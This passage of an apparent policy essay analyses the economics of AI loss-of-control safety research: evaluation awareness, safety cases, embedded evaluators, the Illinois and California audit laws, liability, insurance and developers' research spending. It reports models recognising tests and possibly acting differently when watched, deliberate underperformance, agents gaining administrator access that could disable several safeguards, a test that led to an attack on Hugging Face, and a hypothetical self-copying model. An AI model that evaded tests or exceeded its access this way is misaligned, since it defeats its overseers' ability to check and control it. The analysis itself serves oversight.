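Developers themselves report this problem. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the document in which the company describes its tests of the model. Over the course of training, the rate at which the model's outputs stated that it was being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites reports of evaluation awareness that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on whether a frontier model was misaligned,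 because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. A customer relying on that evaluation would have learned only that the evaluator could not tell whether the model was safe.

A model may detect that it is being tested without showing this in its answers. Heidari and colleagues studied six models whose internal activity can be inspected. They recorded how each model's activity differed between prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and checked whether the same difference separated genuine user requests from the questions in a published honesty test. It did, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best-performing layer. When the models answered 1,000 questions from the honesty test three times each, at least 93.9 per cent of every model's answers showed no sign that the model had detected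 the test. The internal signal barely predicted which answers would show such a sign.

This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because test questions differ in style from ordinary requests, and a model can detect that difference without inferring anything about who is watching. The models studied were also much smaller than the ones frontier developers sell. Still, the study gives a good reason not to assume a test was realistic just because the model's output didn't mention being tested.

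A developer may be able to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested and see how the model then behaves. Li and colleagues list several experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with recognising tests and found that the model's safety-related behaviour changed. Customers and outside evaluators who can only send the model questions and read its answers cannot alter that activity. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon find it hard to make or verify rigorous safety claims about loss of control.

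### Replacing three million tests with an argument

Safety cases are another way to reduce the number of trials needed. A developer argues that a model would have to get past several safeguards to escape, and tests each safeguard separately instead of measuring how often the model escapes. Suppose there are three safeguards, and each fails one time in a hundred. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. Showing that one safeguard fails less than one time in a hundred takes about 300 trials without a failure, so the developer needs about 900 trials in total, though this gives somewhat less confidence in the combined figure.

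Testers can also tell a model to attack a safeguard, and then it matters less whether the model knows it is being tested. But a model trying to hide its abilities could still attack badly on purpose.

The calculation is weakest in its assumption that the safeguards fail independently. In June, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the service that stored their software packages, and an agent with that kind of access might switch off several safeguards at once. If this happens in one run in 10,000, the combined failure rate is also about one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated rate. The 900 trials would probably not reveal it.

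Outside experts can catch a weak argument that a customer could hardly catch alone. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report with a section on the danger of AI systems automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's case rested on a survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing its sample size, its question framing, and earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

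METR criticized the quality of the argument but did not establish that the model was dangerous. A buyer would still have had to decide what a poorly supported safety claim was worth, but would have had a reason, from someone other than the seller, to doubt it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside experts work inside their companies as "embedded evaluators". The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, so they could watch training, interview staff and look into problems that would not be visible in the finished product. This would address the buyer's lack of information and some of the difficulty of testing a model from outside.

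Anthropic was the first developer to give METR employee-level access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the company announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Under the terms described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may question the redactions publicly but may not reveal what they cover. METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

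Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at that level while it reviews a chapter on chemical and biological weapons. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. This problem is hard to resolve through negotiation because the details of how a company trains a model may be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence about the model's risks.

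These arrangements are evidence that outsiders can check some things about a developer, but they do much less to help buyers compare developers. METR's access to Anthropic gives buyers no information about how safe a rival's model is, and one evaluator's report may not cover the same things as another's. The arrangements are also voluntary, so a developer with something to hide can decline to make one.

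### What the audit laws oblige developers to buy

Air passengers cannot inspect an aircraft either, but they buy tickets because they trust a regulator to have inspected it. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an auditing bill, quotes a June essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for similar treatment of frontier AI. He wanted qualified third parties to test the most capable models for four risks, including loss of control, and the government to have the power to block the release of any model that failed.

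No American state has gone that far, but Illinois will require some developers to buy safety audits. Its Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, places its heaviest requirements on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, they must hire independent third parties to audit them every year, whether or not their customers care about the audits. A law that made developers insure against catastrophe could also create demand for evaluation, because insurers would want evidence before setting a price.

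The developer has to buy an audit, which is narrower than proof of safety. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains that each large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including risks from its internal use of its own models, such as a model getting round oversight. The auditor then checks compliance. If a framework promises 1,000 tests before release, an auditor can confirm that the company ran them, but the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

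A compliance audit is still worth having. OpenAI was not running its monitoring software on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. An auditor with a list of promised safeguards could have found such a gap without solving any scientific problem, if the framework had promised monitoring there. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) notes that the attorney general and the state emergency agency will get the full audit reports, while the public gets redacted summaries. Officials will therefore be able to see more of an auditor's findings than buyers will.

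TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the law makes private auditors reach highly subjective judgements without national standards or certification, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. He seems right about checking whether a company followed its procedures. His claim is much less convincing for judging whether a model would hide its aims, because researchers who specialise in that question cannot yet answer it reliably.

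Another objection, reported in Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), came from the director of a group representing AI startups, who said audits would drain small companies' capital. But few startups have revenue above $500 million, so the direct cost should fall on companies that can easily afford it. The penalties are mild for companies of that size. Illinois can seek up to $3 million per violation, which a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about every half-hour.

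California sets standards for AI auditors but does not require anyone to buy an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes Senate Bill 813 as a voluntary framework. The bill provides for independent verification organisations, which must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

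The version of SB 813 that the Assembly committee examined in July provided for two kinds of standard, one to measure whether a system met California's legal requirements and one to measure whether it substantially exceeded them. Careful sellers in Akerlof's market lack a trustworthy mark of the second kind, which would let them charge for their care. But under the same version, failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a company liable, so a careless developer could go without the mark. Whether it lost sales would depend on how much buyers valued safety.

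The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also creates some demand. Companies that sign it agree to have independent evaluators assess their riskiest models, with some exceptions. For example, a developer is exempt if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The EU's AI Act also has a lower computing threshold than the Illinois law. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) gives the EU threshold as 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois one.

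These rules all create paid evaluation work, and some of that money may support research into better tests. But they do not require developers to fund research into why models form unintended goals or how to build models that do not. A developer could pass every audit Illinois requires without spending anything on either, unless it had committed to such research in its own framework.

### When the audited company chooses the auditor

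An audit helps buyers only if careless sellers tend to fail it. In the example with careful and careless sellers in equal numbers, suppose an auditor passes every careful seller and one careless seller in five. Of every six sellers that pass, five are careful, so buyers will pay 12.5 more (five-sixths of 15) for a model that has passed. A careful seller spends 10 and gains 2.5 before paying the auditor. If it stopped taking care, it would save the 10 and have a one-in-five chance of earning the 12.5, which also averages 2.5. If the auditor were any more lenient, carelessness would be more profitable on average.

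Auditors have reasons to be lenient when their clients choose them. Suppose an audit firm earns $5 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for ten years. A harsh report that raises the chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points costs the firm $10 million on average. Very few developers are large enough for the Illinois law to cover them, so an auditor that loses one client will struggle to find another. A regulator could remove most of this pressure by assigning auditors and paying them from a fund that all developers pay into.

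Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture shows how an evaluator's interests can become entangled with those of the company it assesses. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

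Anthropic proposed in June that the law should require evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer. Accenture might qualify if Anthropic meant only shares. But Accenture makes money by helping clients use Claude, so it would have a reason to avoid a report that might discourage those clients from using it, and buyers would be right to discount its approval.

METR, the evaluator with the widest access to Anthropic's systems, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them. A developer that disliked a report could withdraw both, so METR still faces some pressure. It avoids the conflict of interest of depending on a client's fees, but only because someone other than the developer or its customers pays for the work.

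## Harm that falls on everyone: externality, liability and insurance

### A buyer who knows everything

Buyers would have very little reason to pay for safety even if METR or another independent evaluator could measure exactly how likely each developer's models were to escape human control, and published the results for free. Those results would let buyers identify the safest developer without waiting for a disaster.

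If ten developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a terminal failure over the next decade, together they expose everybody to a risk of about 1 per cent. If one of them eliminated its own risk, the total would fall to about 0.9 per cent for its customers and everyone else alike. A buyer who switched to that developer could still be killed by another developer's model.

Each customer who switches to a safer developer also has little effect on the risk. If 100 million customers together pay for research that lowers the chance of a fatal failure by one in 1,000, each customer's share lowers his own chance of dying by one in 100 billion. American government agencies value an average life at around $10 million, a figure Jones (2025) uses in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* At that value, the switch is worth a hundredth of a cent to the customer. If the failure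 would kill all eight billion people alive, and their lives are valued equally, the switch is worth about $800,000 to humanity. A customer who paid a dollar more for the safe model would therefore spend far more than his own safety gain is worth, even though the benefit to everyone else would far exceed the dollar.

These numbers are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on them. Even if each developer had a 10 per cent chance of causing a terminal failure, switching would be worth less than a cent to the buyer.

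*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, illustrates the problem with a noisy bakery. Customers might all prefer quiet bakeries, but a single purchase wouldn't noticeably reduce the noise, so they buy the cheaper bread and the bakery that ignores its noise does well. The neighbours can still solve this by negotiating with the bakery, which might give them free bread or be paid to be quieter.

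Negotiation works if few people are affected and they can agree on who has a right to what. It fails for citywide air pollution, but a city has a government that can measure the air and set rules. Controlling pollution that spreads worldwide requires governments to agree with one another. The essay treats AI as the hardest case because the harm would be global and delayed, and people disagree about whether it will happen.

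The premise that harm falls mostly on outsiders is weaker for small failures. If an AI agent wipes a company's database, the company using the agent suffers most of the harm and would get most of the benefit of preventing it. But the share of harm that falls on outsiders tends to grow with the size of the failure, and in a terminal failure they suffer nearly all of it.

### A public good made from private ones

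In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues classify goods by whether people can be kept from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. The table adds examples from AI.

| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves no less for others |
|---|---|---|
| **People can be excluded** | Private good: an oil reserve, or a safety researcher's time | Club good: a satellite network, or a safety technique that a developer keeps secret |
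| **People cannot be excluded** | Common good: fish in the ocean | Public good: a stable climate, or a lower risk of AI catastrophe |

A developer that does loss-of-control research pays the full cost of researchers and computing power, but the resulting safety is a public good, shared with the world. Blomquist and colleagues expect companies and countries to invest too little because each can benefit from what the others spend.

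How much damage this does depends on how people's contributions combine. Economists call something a best-shot good when one success is enough for everyone. For example, if one team found a reliable way to tell whether a model was hiding its aims, every developer could use it, so one generous funder could pay for the work on everyone's behalf.

Keeping AI systems under control is closer to a weakest-link good, because safety depends heavily on the least careful developer. Suppose ten developers each pose a 0.1 per cent risk. If nine eliminated their risk but the tenth let its own rise to 1 per cent, everyone would be in about as much danger as before. A funder that pays for a discovery therefore also has to get it adopted by developers who may not want it.

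Blomquist and colleagues have doubts about calling AI safety a public good. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and governments that could do most about it may escape blame. Companies might also invest less if they expected to have to share their results. And some safety techniques make models more capable, which gives the owners of those techniques a reason to keep them secret. For example, a better understanding of a model's internal workings could help people oversee it or build a more powerful one.

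These are good reasons to be careful with the label, but they mostly apply to the tools rather than to the reduction in catastrophic risk that the tools produce. If a technique also improves a developer's product, the developer has a private reason to pay for it, which supports the weak thesis more than the strong one.

Blomquist and colleagues raise a more serious challenge to the premise. They suggest that states may form what the economist Mancur Olson called a privileged group, in which at least one member gains so much from a public good that it would pay for it alone. At $10 million a life, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American. For 340 million Americans that comes to $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year, without counting any benefit to the rest of the world. The United States would therefore have a selfish reason to pay for a great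 deal of loss-of-control research, even if other countries benefited for free.

So the premise applies much better to customers and companies than to the largest governments. Governments may underinvest for other reasons, such as fear that a rival will spend its money on more powerful AI instead. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* adds that politicians favour short-term gains because voters rarely hold them responsible for long-term consequences.

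### What society should be willing to pay

Jones estimates how much a society should spend if it cares only about people alive today. In his model, AI poses a single risk of extinction about ten years from now. People divide their income between consumption and reducing that risk. They should keep spending on safety until another dollar of consumption is worth as much to them as the extra chance of survival it would buy. At that point,

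s / (1 − s) = η × δ × L

where s is the share of income spent on safety and δ is the remaining risk. L is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of an average American's consumption. With a risk of 1 per cent and a cautious 0.01 for η, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent. Society should then spend slightly less than 1.8 per cent of its income on safety.

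In the full model, η depends on how much society has already spent. Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, which would reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

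| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The initial risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from a range for each assumption. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Roughly, the first dollar is worth spending only if

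ξ × T × B > 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years available, and B is the value of removing that risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were five times less effective, it would be 0.6, and society should spend nothing.

The effectiveness of spending is the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of research removes. It is also hard to see how researchers could usefully spend 15.8 per cent of GDP, although Jones's figure covers any spending that reduces the risk. He compares it with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up economic activity worth about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, though he does not claim that 4 per cent was the right amount.

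Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a different question and get much larger numbers. They imagine a planner acting for all of humanity when AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. They assume that consumption will grow by 30 per cent a year if things go well, but that there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies immediately. They calculate that the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of humanity's consumption, every year for ever, to remove that chance.

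This uses logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. In this case their model reduces to a short formula for the share of consumption that the planner would give up:

1 − e^(−p × (ln C + g/r))

Here p is the chance of extinction, C is initial consumption divided by the minimum needed to stay alive, g is the growth rate, and r is the planner's discount rate. With g at 30 per cent and r at 3 per cent, g/r is 10. The published results imply a C of about 47,000, so ln C is about 10.8 and the planner gives up 87.5 per cent.

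People today cannot plausibly consume 47,000 times what they need to survive. But if C were 100, the planner would still give up about 77 per cent. The figure also depends on the growth assumption, and is 71 per cent with the original C and growth of 5 per cent a year. Faced with a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction, followed by another 1 per cent chance 50 years later, the planner would give up about 25 per cent at the original growth rate.

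The planner's attitude to risk matters far more when Growiec and Prettner ask whether humanity should build such AI at all. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept a 45 per cent chance of immediate extinction in return for 30 per cent growth. Raising the measure of risk aversion from 1 to 1.5, which they consider more realistic, lowers the acceptable chance to 0.28 per cent. At 1.5, well-being has an upper limit however much people consume, so even enormous wealth cannot make up for much risk of extinction.

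Jones's analysis is more useful for setting a budget because it allows for spending that achieves little. Growiec and Prettner assume that the payment removes the danger completely, so they estimate what complete safety would be worth. Both analyses find that society should be willing to pay a great deal under a wide range of assumptions. The buyer in the first example would pay a hundredth of a cent because he could not make anyone else contribute. A tax could make others contribute, and Jones asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research.

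### When the harm is larger than the developer

A government could also make developers pay for the harm they cause and leave them to work out how to prevent it. A developer that had to compensate everyone its systems injured would bear the full cost of being careless, and the externality would disappear. This works only if the developer can pay. A company whose assets are smaller than the harm it could cause is called judgment-proof. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in 1986.

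Let x be what a developer spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that spending, H the harm an accident would do, and W the developer's assets. Society wants the developer to choose the x that minimises

x + p(x) × H

The developer cannot lose more than it has, so it minimises

x + p(x) × min(H, W)

If H is smaller than W, the two are the same, and liability gives the developer the right incentive. Suppose instead that the developer has $1.5 trillion and an accident would do $15 trillion of harm. Halving a 1 per cent risk is then worth $75 billion to society but only $7.5 billion to the developer. The table shows what happens if every halving of the risk costs $10 billion.

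| Reduction in risk | Cost | Value to society | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.5% | $10 billion | $75 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 0.5% to 0.25% | $10 billion | $37.5 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 0.25% to 0.125% | $10 billion | $18.8 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 0.125% to 0.0625% | $10 billion | $9.4 billion | $0.9 billion |

Society would like the developer to spend $30 billion to halve the risk three times. The developer would not pay for even one halving, because a developer with $15 billion in assets would value the first at only $75 million.

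Victims might collect far less than $1.5 trillion. Much of an AI company's value comes from profits that investors expect it to make in the future, and a catastrophe would eliminate those profits. Victims also could not recover the rest from shareholders, who are not personally liable for the company's debts.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews research that complicates Shavell's model. If an accident bankrupts a developer, its victims can claim whatever money it has left, so the developer would have lost any money it spent on care anyway. This makes care slightly cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt. If the risk of such an accident is 1 per cent, a dollar of care still costs the company about 99 cents on average.

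How much a company spends on care also depends on what is most likely to bankrupt it. If that is an accident, the owners may spend more than society would want, because they would lose future profits as well as current assets. If it is poor sales, they may spend even less than Shavell's model predicts. The second case would apply to a developer that fears falling so far behind its rivals that it fails.

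According to the same review, studies of environmental damage strongly suggest that companies take less care when they cannot pay for the harm they might do, and that requiring them to buy insurance can help. But those studies concern harms that other companies have caused before, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate p(x).

The review also finds that liability matters more when the victims are outsiders, because customers can partly protect themselves by buying elsewhere. One of its examples is an AI model that copies itself onto other computers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. The attack on Hugging Face also came from a test and harmed an outsider.

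### Charging for near misses

Developers can afford to pay for precursor incidents, so a legislature could charge them for a catastrophe in advance by adding its expected harm to what they pay for each incident. If there were one $15 trillion catastrophe for every 1,000 precursor incidents, that charge would be $15 billion per incident. A measure that halved the rate of both incidents and catastrophes would then save the developer as much as it saved society.

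A charge of $15 billion would far exceed what developers face now. It is 150 times the value of what Hugging Face's chief executive requested from OpenAI after the July attack, and 5,000 times the maximum penalty per violation under the Illinois law.

Nobody knows how many precursor incidents occur for each catastrophe. If there are 100,000, the right charge for each incident is $150 million. If there are 100, it is $150 billion, and a few incidents could bankrupt a company that posed no more danger than its competitors. The ratio could also change as models improve.

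A large charge would discourage developers from looking for incidents. Anthropic, which found its breaches by searching its own records, would have had a strong reason not to look if each discovery had cost it $15 billion. A legislature could reduce this problem by charging much less for incidents that developers report themselves, and much more for those that somebody else discovers. It would also need to require monitoring, because otherwise developers would pay least by not looking.

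Even a charge set too low would help, because it would make developers pay for some of the danger while they still had the money. It would work best for catastrophes that resemble their precursors. A developer could avoid every charge by preventing small escapes and still do nothing about a model that would not try to escape until it could do so on a large scale.

### Making developers buy insurance

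Insurance can turn an unaffordable loss into a regular bill. Suppose a developer had to insure itself against the full $15 trillion, and its insurer knew that the risk was 1 per cent a year. A fair premium would be $150 billion a year. Halving the risk would save the developer $75 billion a year, which is what the reduction is worth to society.

A judgment-proof company has no reason to buy this insurance unless the law requires it to, because it would be paying to cover claims it could not have paid anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore argues that a mandate is needed, and notes that ordinary policies typically exclude the relevant catastrophic risks.

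But no insurer has $15 trillion either, so the law would have to require much less cover. In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance strengthens a company's incentive to take care only if the cover exceeds the company's own assets. A company with $1.5 trillion already stands to lose the first $100 billion of any claim against it, so making it insure that $100 billion would replace the threat of a large loss with a premium and leave its incentive no stronger. The same policy would do much more to strengthen the incentive of a developer worth $10 billion, because it would raise the amount at stake tenfold.

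The premium also has to reflect the developer's actual risk. For $100 billion of cover, a fair premium is $1 billion a year for a developer with a 1 per cent annual risk and $100 million for one with a 0.1 per cent risk. An insurer that could not tell the two apart might charge each $550 million. The careful developer would then get no discount for its care, and both would have less to fear from an accident because the insurer would pay for it, an effect economists call moral hazard.

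An insurer can reduce moral hazard by inspecting its clients, requiring them to follow a safety code or refusing to cover them. It can also pay for research, as American car insurers do by jointly funding an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. An insurer that covered every frontier developer would have a similar reason to fund loss-of-control research, because it would benefit from fewer claims whichever developer used the results.

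This would create a private buyer for at least some of the research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a law that would bring about a single specialised insurer for the major developers, preferably a mutual owned by its policyholders. The insurer would cover catastrophes and leave routine accidents to other policies. The law would forbid a developer from relying on an insurer it alone owned, since that would only move the risk from one part of the company to another.

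Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, although he says the company did not fund the research. He acknowledges that insurance may not succeed, since the car insurers' cooperation is unusual and critics have found insurers charging too little to win customers or encouraging clients to treat safety requirements as a formality. A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut, but if the developers owned it together, they might prefer low premiums to strict inspections. An outside regulator would still have to check that the insurer was doing its job.

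### The nuclear precedent

The United States has tried something similar with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the federal government agreed to cover some of the cost of a serious accident at a commercial reactor. According to Trout, the scheme encouraged companies to take out more private insurance, because they knew what the government would cover beyond it. But the government charged roughly flat fees, so a safe plant had no financial advantage over a dangerous one.

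Government support can create moral hazard, because a developer has less reason to prevent an accident if it expects the state to rescue it or compensate its victims. The state cannot easily promise to withhold such help, especially if the economy depends on the developer's models. Concern about moral hazard led the government to phase out its guarantee to nuclear reactor operators and have the industry share more of the risk. Operators buy private insurance, and all of them contribute, up to a limit, if an accident costs more than that insurance covers.

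Such a pool would give AI developers a reason to care about one another's safety. If ten developers shared the cost of a $100 billion accident equally, each would pay $10 billion, even if nine had done nothing wrong. Those nine would want to inspect the tenth and make it adopt techniques the others had found useful. This would help with the weakest-link problem, which a single generous funder could not solve.

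The pool would reduce the tenth developer's incentive to take care, since it would pay only a tenth of the cost of its accident. The pool would have to charge developers with poor safety records more, or be able to expel them. Expulsion would work as a threat only if a developer could not legally operate outside the pool.

The nuclear industry also had the advantage that it could learn from accidents. Blomquist and colleagues note that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island led to safety improvements in the United States and later contributed to international standards. The reactor's operator, insurers and regulator all survived to pay claims and change the rules.

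### Why insurance cannot price extinction

After human extinction, nobody would be left to make an insurance claim or pay one. A fair premium is based on the payments an insurer expects to make, so it includes nothing for extinction.

This can give the more dangerous developer a lower premium. Suppose one developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident and no chance of causing extinction. Another has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of causing the same accident and a 0.5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The fair annual premium is $1 billion for the first developer and $500 million for the second.

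An insurer's managers would themselves want to survive, so they might add a surcharge, but a competitor could offer the same policy without one. A single compulsory insurer could add the surcharge without losing business, but it would be acting as a regulator, because the surcharge would not cover any claim it expected to pay.

Liability has the same gap, because the developer's owners would lose everything in an extinction whether or not the law held them responsible. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives them no additional reason to prevent one. A legislature can still make them pay beforehand by taxing the training of dangerous models according to its best estimate of the risk, and it could spend the money on research.

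## Who pays for the research now, and which parts they fund

Without a tax on AI training to fund it, loss-of-control research depends on what AI developers, governments and charities choose to spend. Developers have the most money, and their published safety work mainly covers methods that also improve their products or help them satisfy regulators.

### What one developer spends

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that safety work used about 6 per cent of its AI research computing power in a sample week in July (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12 per cent. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work that advanced both safety and capability equally under capability. It also says that compute is an imperfect measure, since some safety research relies more on human expertise (Business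 Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*).

Anthropic's draft share prospectus did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, but other figures allow a rough estimate. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. At most 27 per cent of its compute spending served paying customers, according to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

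Safety's 6 per cent share of research would be about $390 million over six months if research took 73 per cent of the total, or about $270 million if it took half. These estimates apply figures from one week in July to the six months before it, and they leave out salaries. They probably also include work on misuse, in which case the amount for loss of control is smaller. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, but the compute figures do not show how many work on safety.

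A few hundred million dollars is a lot for such a young field, but it is a small part of Anthropic's budget and well below what some researchers have asked for. Gan cites a 2024 article by Yoshua Bengio and others that called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

OpenAI made a more ambitious promise in 2023, when it pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured so far to its superalignment work over four years. The pledge excluded compute secured later, and developers' compute grows quickly. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, a fifth of the original stock would average only about 5 per cent of what the company used over the four years. OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team long before the four years were up.

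Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that its numbers would probably change if developers coordinated on slowing down. Safety's share would presumably rise, which would mean competition is reducing it now.

### Which methods the companies published

Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, studied how developers divided their published safety research among methods. They collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in the category that fitted it best.

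| Method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: using people's judgements to train models, including on work that people struggle to check | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability: translating a model's internal workings into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness: making models behave acceptably on unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations: testing for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
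| Power-seeking: measuring and reducing a model's tendency to gather power and resources | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty: making models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design: building new kinds of AI that are safer from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment: building models that misbehave, in order to study them | 1 | 1% |
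| Multi-agent safety: preventing harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Control: keeping a model from doing harm even if its aims are bad | 0 | 0% |

The top four categories account for 69 of the 80 papers. The lower rows have so few papers that one more would have doubled the count for model organisms.

The study could not count unpublished work, which is its main limitation. Companies sometimes have good reasons to keep safety research secret. A paper on how to make a model resist attacks may help attackers, and a technique that makes models both safer and more capable may help competitors. Robustness in particular may therefore get more attention than the table shows. The search also missed some public work. Papers on Melting Pot, Google DeepMind's set of tests for cooperation between AI systems, did not meet the search criteria.

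### Why some methods attract so little

Because of the missing work, Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each method. They considered three incentives:

- **Reputation:** a record of safety attracts staff and customers, and avoiding accidents protects it.
- **Regulation:** some research helps a company comply with the law.
- **Usefulness:** some research makes the product better.

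They left out the values of companies' leaders and employees because it was unclear how these would affect the choice between methods, and because companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes grew.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a chatbot less likely to insult people, less likely to produce text that a regulator might prohibit, and much more helpful. But the same category includes debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning and a person decides who is right. Debate is meant for when people cannot check an AI system's work unaided, and it was not ready for use in products in 2024. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour techniques that would benefit them sooner, so the 39 per cent probably overstates how much work went into supervising AI systems more capable than people.

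All three incentives for companies to fund research on power-seeking were weak. Most of the danger came from future systems, so preventing it would do little for a company's reputation in 2024. Gathering power and resources is often legal, which makes it hard to regulate directly, although the threat of liability for a serious accident might help. Reducing power-seeking could also make a product worse. For example, a business that uses an AI system to manage its supply chain wants the system to make complex plans and keep pursuing its goals, the same tendencies that worry researchers.

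Safety by design had even less to offer a company. One version would give mathematical proof that a system's risk is below some threshold. Another, called agent foundations, tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation precisely enough to build AI on firmer principles. Both are long-term, uncertain projects that get little public attention, and a regulator cannot easily require a company to make a discovery. A system proven safe might also be simpler and less capable than its competitors, at least at first.

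Research on model organisms could harm the company that does it. If a developer builds a deceptive model and shows that standard safety training does not remove the deception, the results may encourage new regulation. They may also make the company easier to sue after an accident, because plaintiffs could show that it knew of the danger. Researchers at Anthropic pioneered this work anyway, which suggests that companies sometimes pay for research because their staff think it matters.

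Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would still have little reason to pursue model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design. They expected more work on control, honesty and unlearning, and on power-seeking once AI systems began to show it.

### What has changed since 2024

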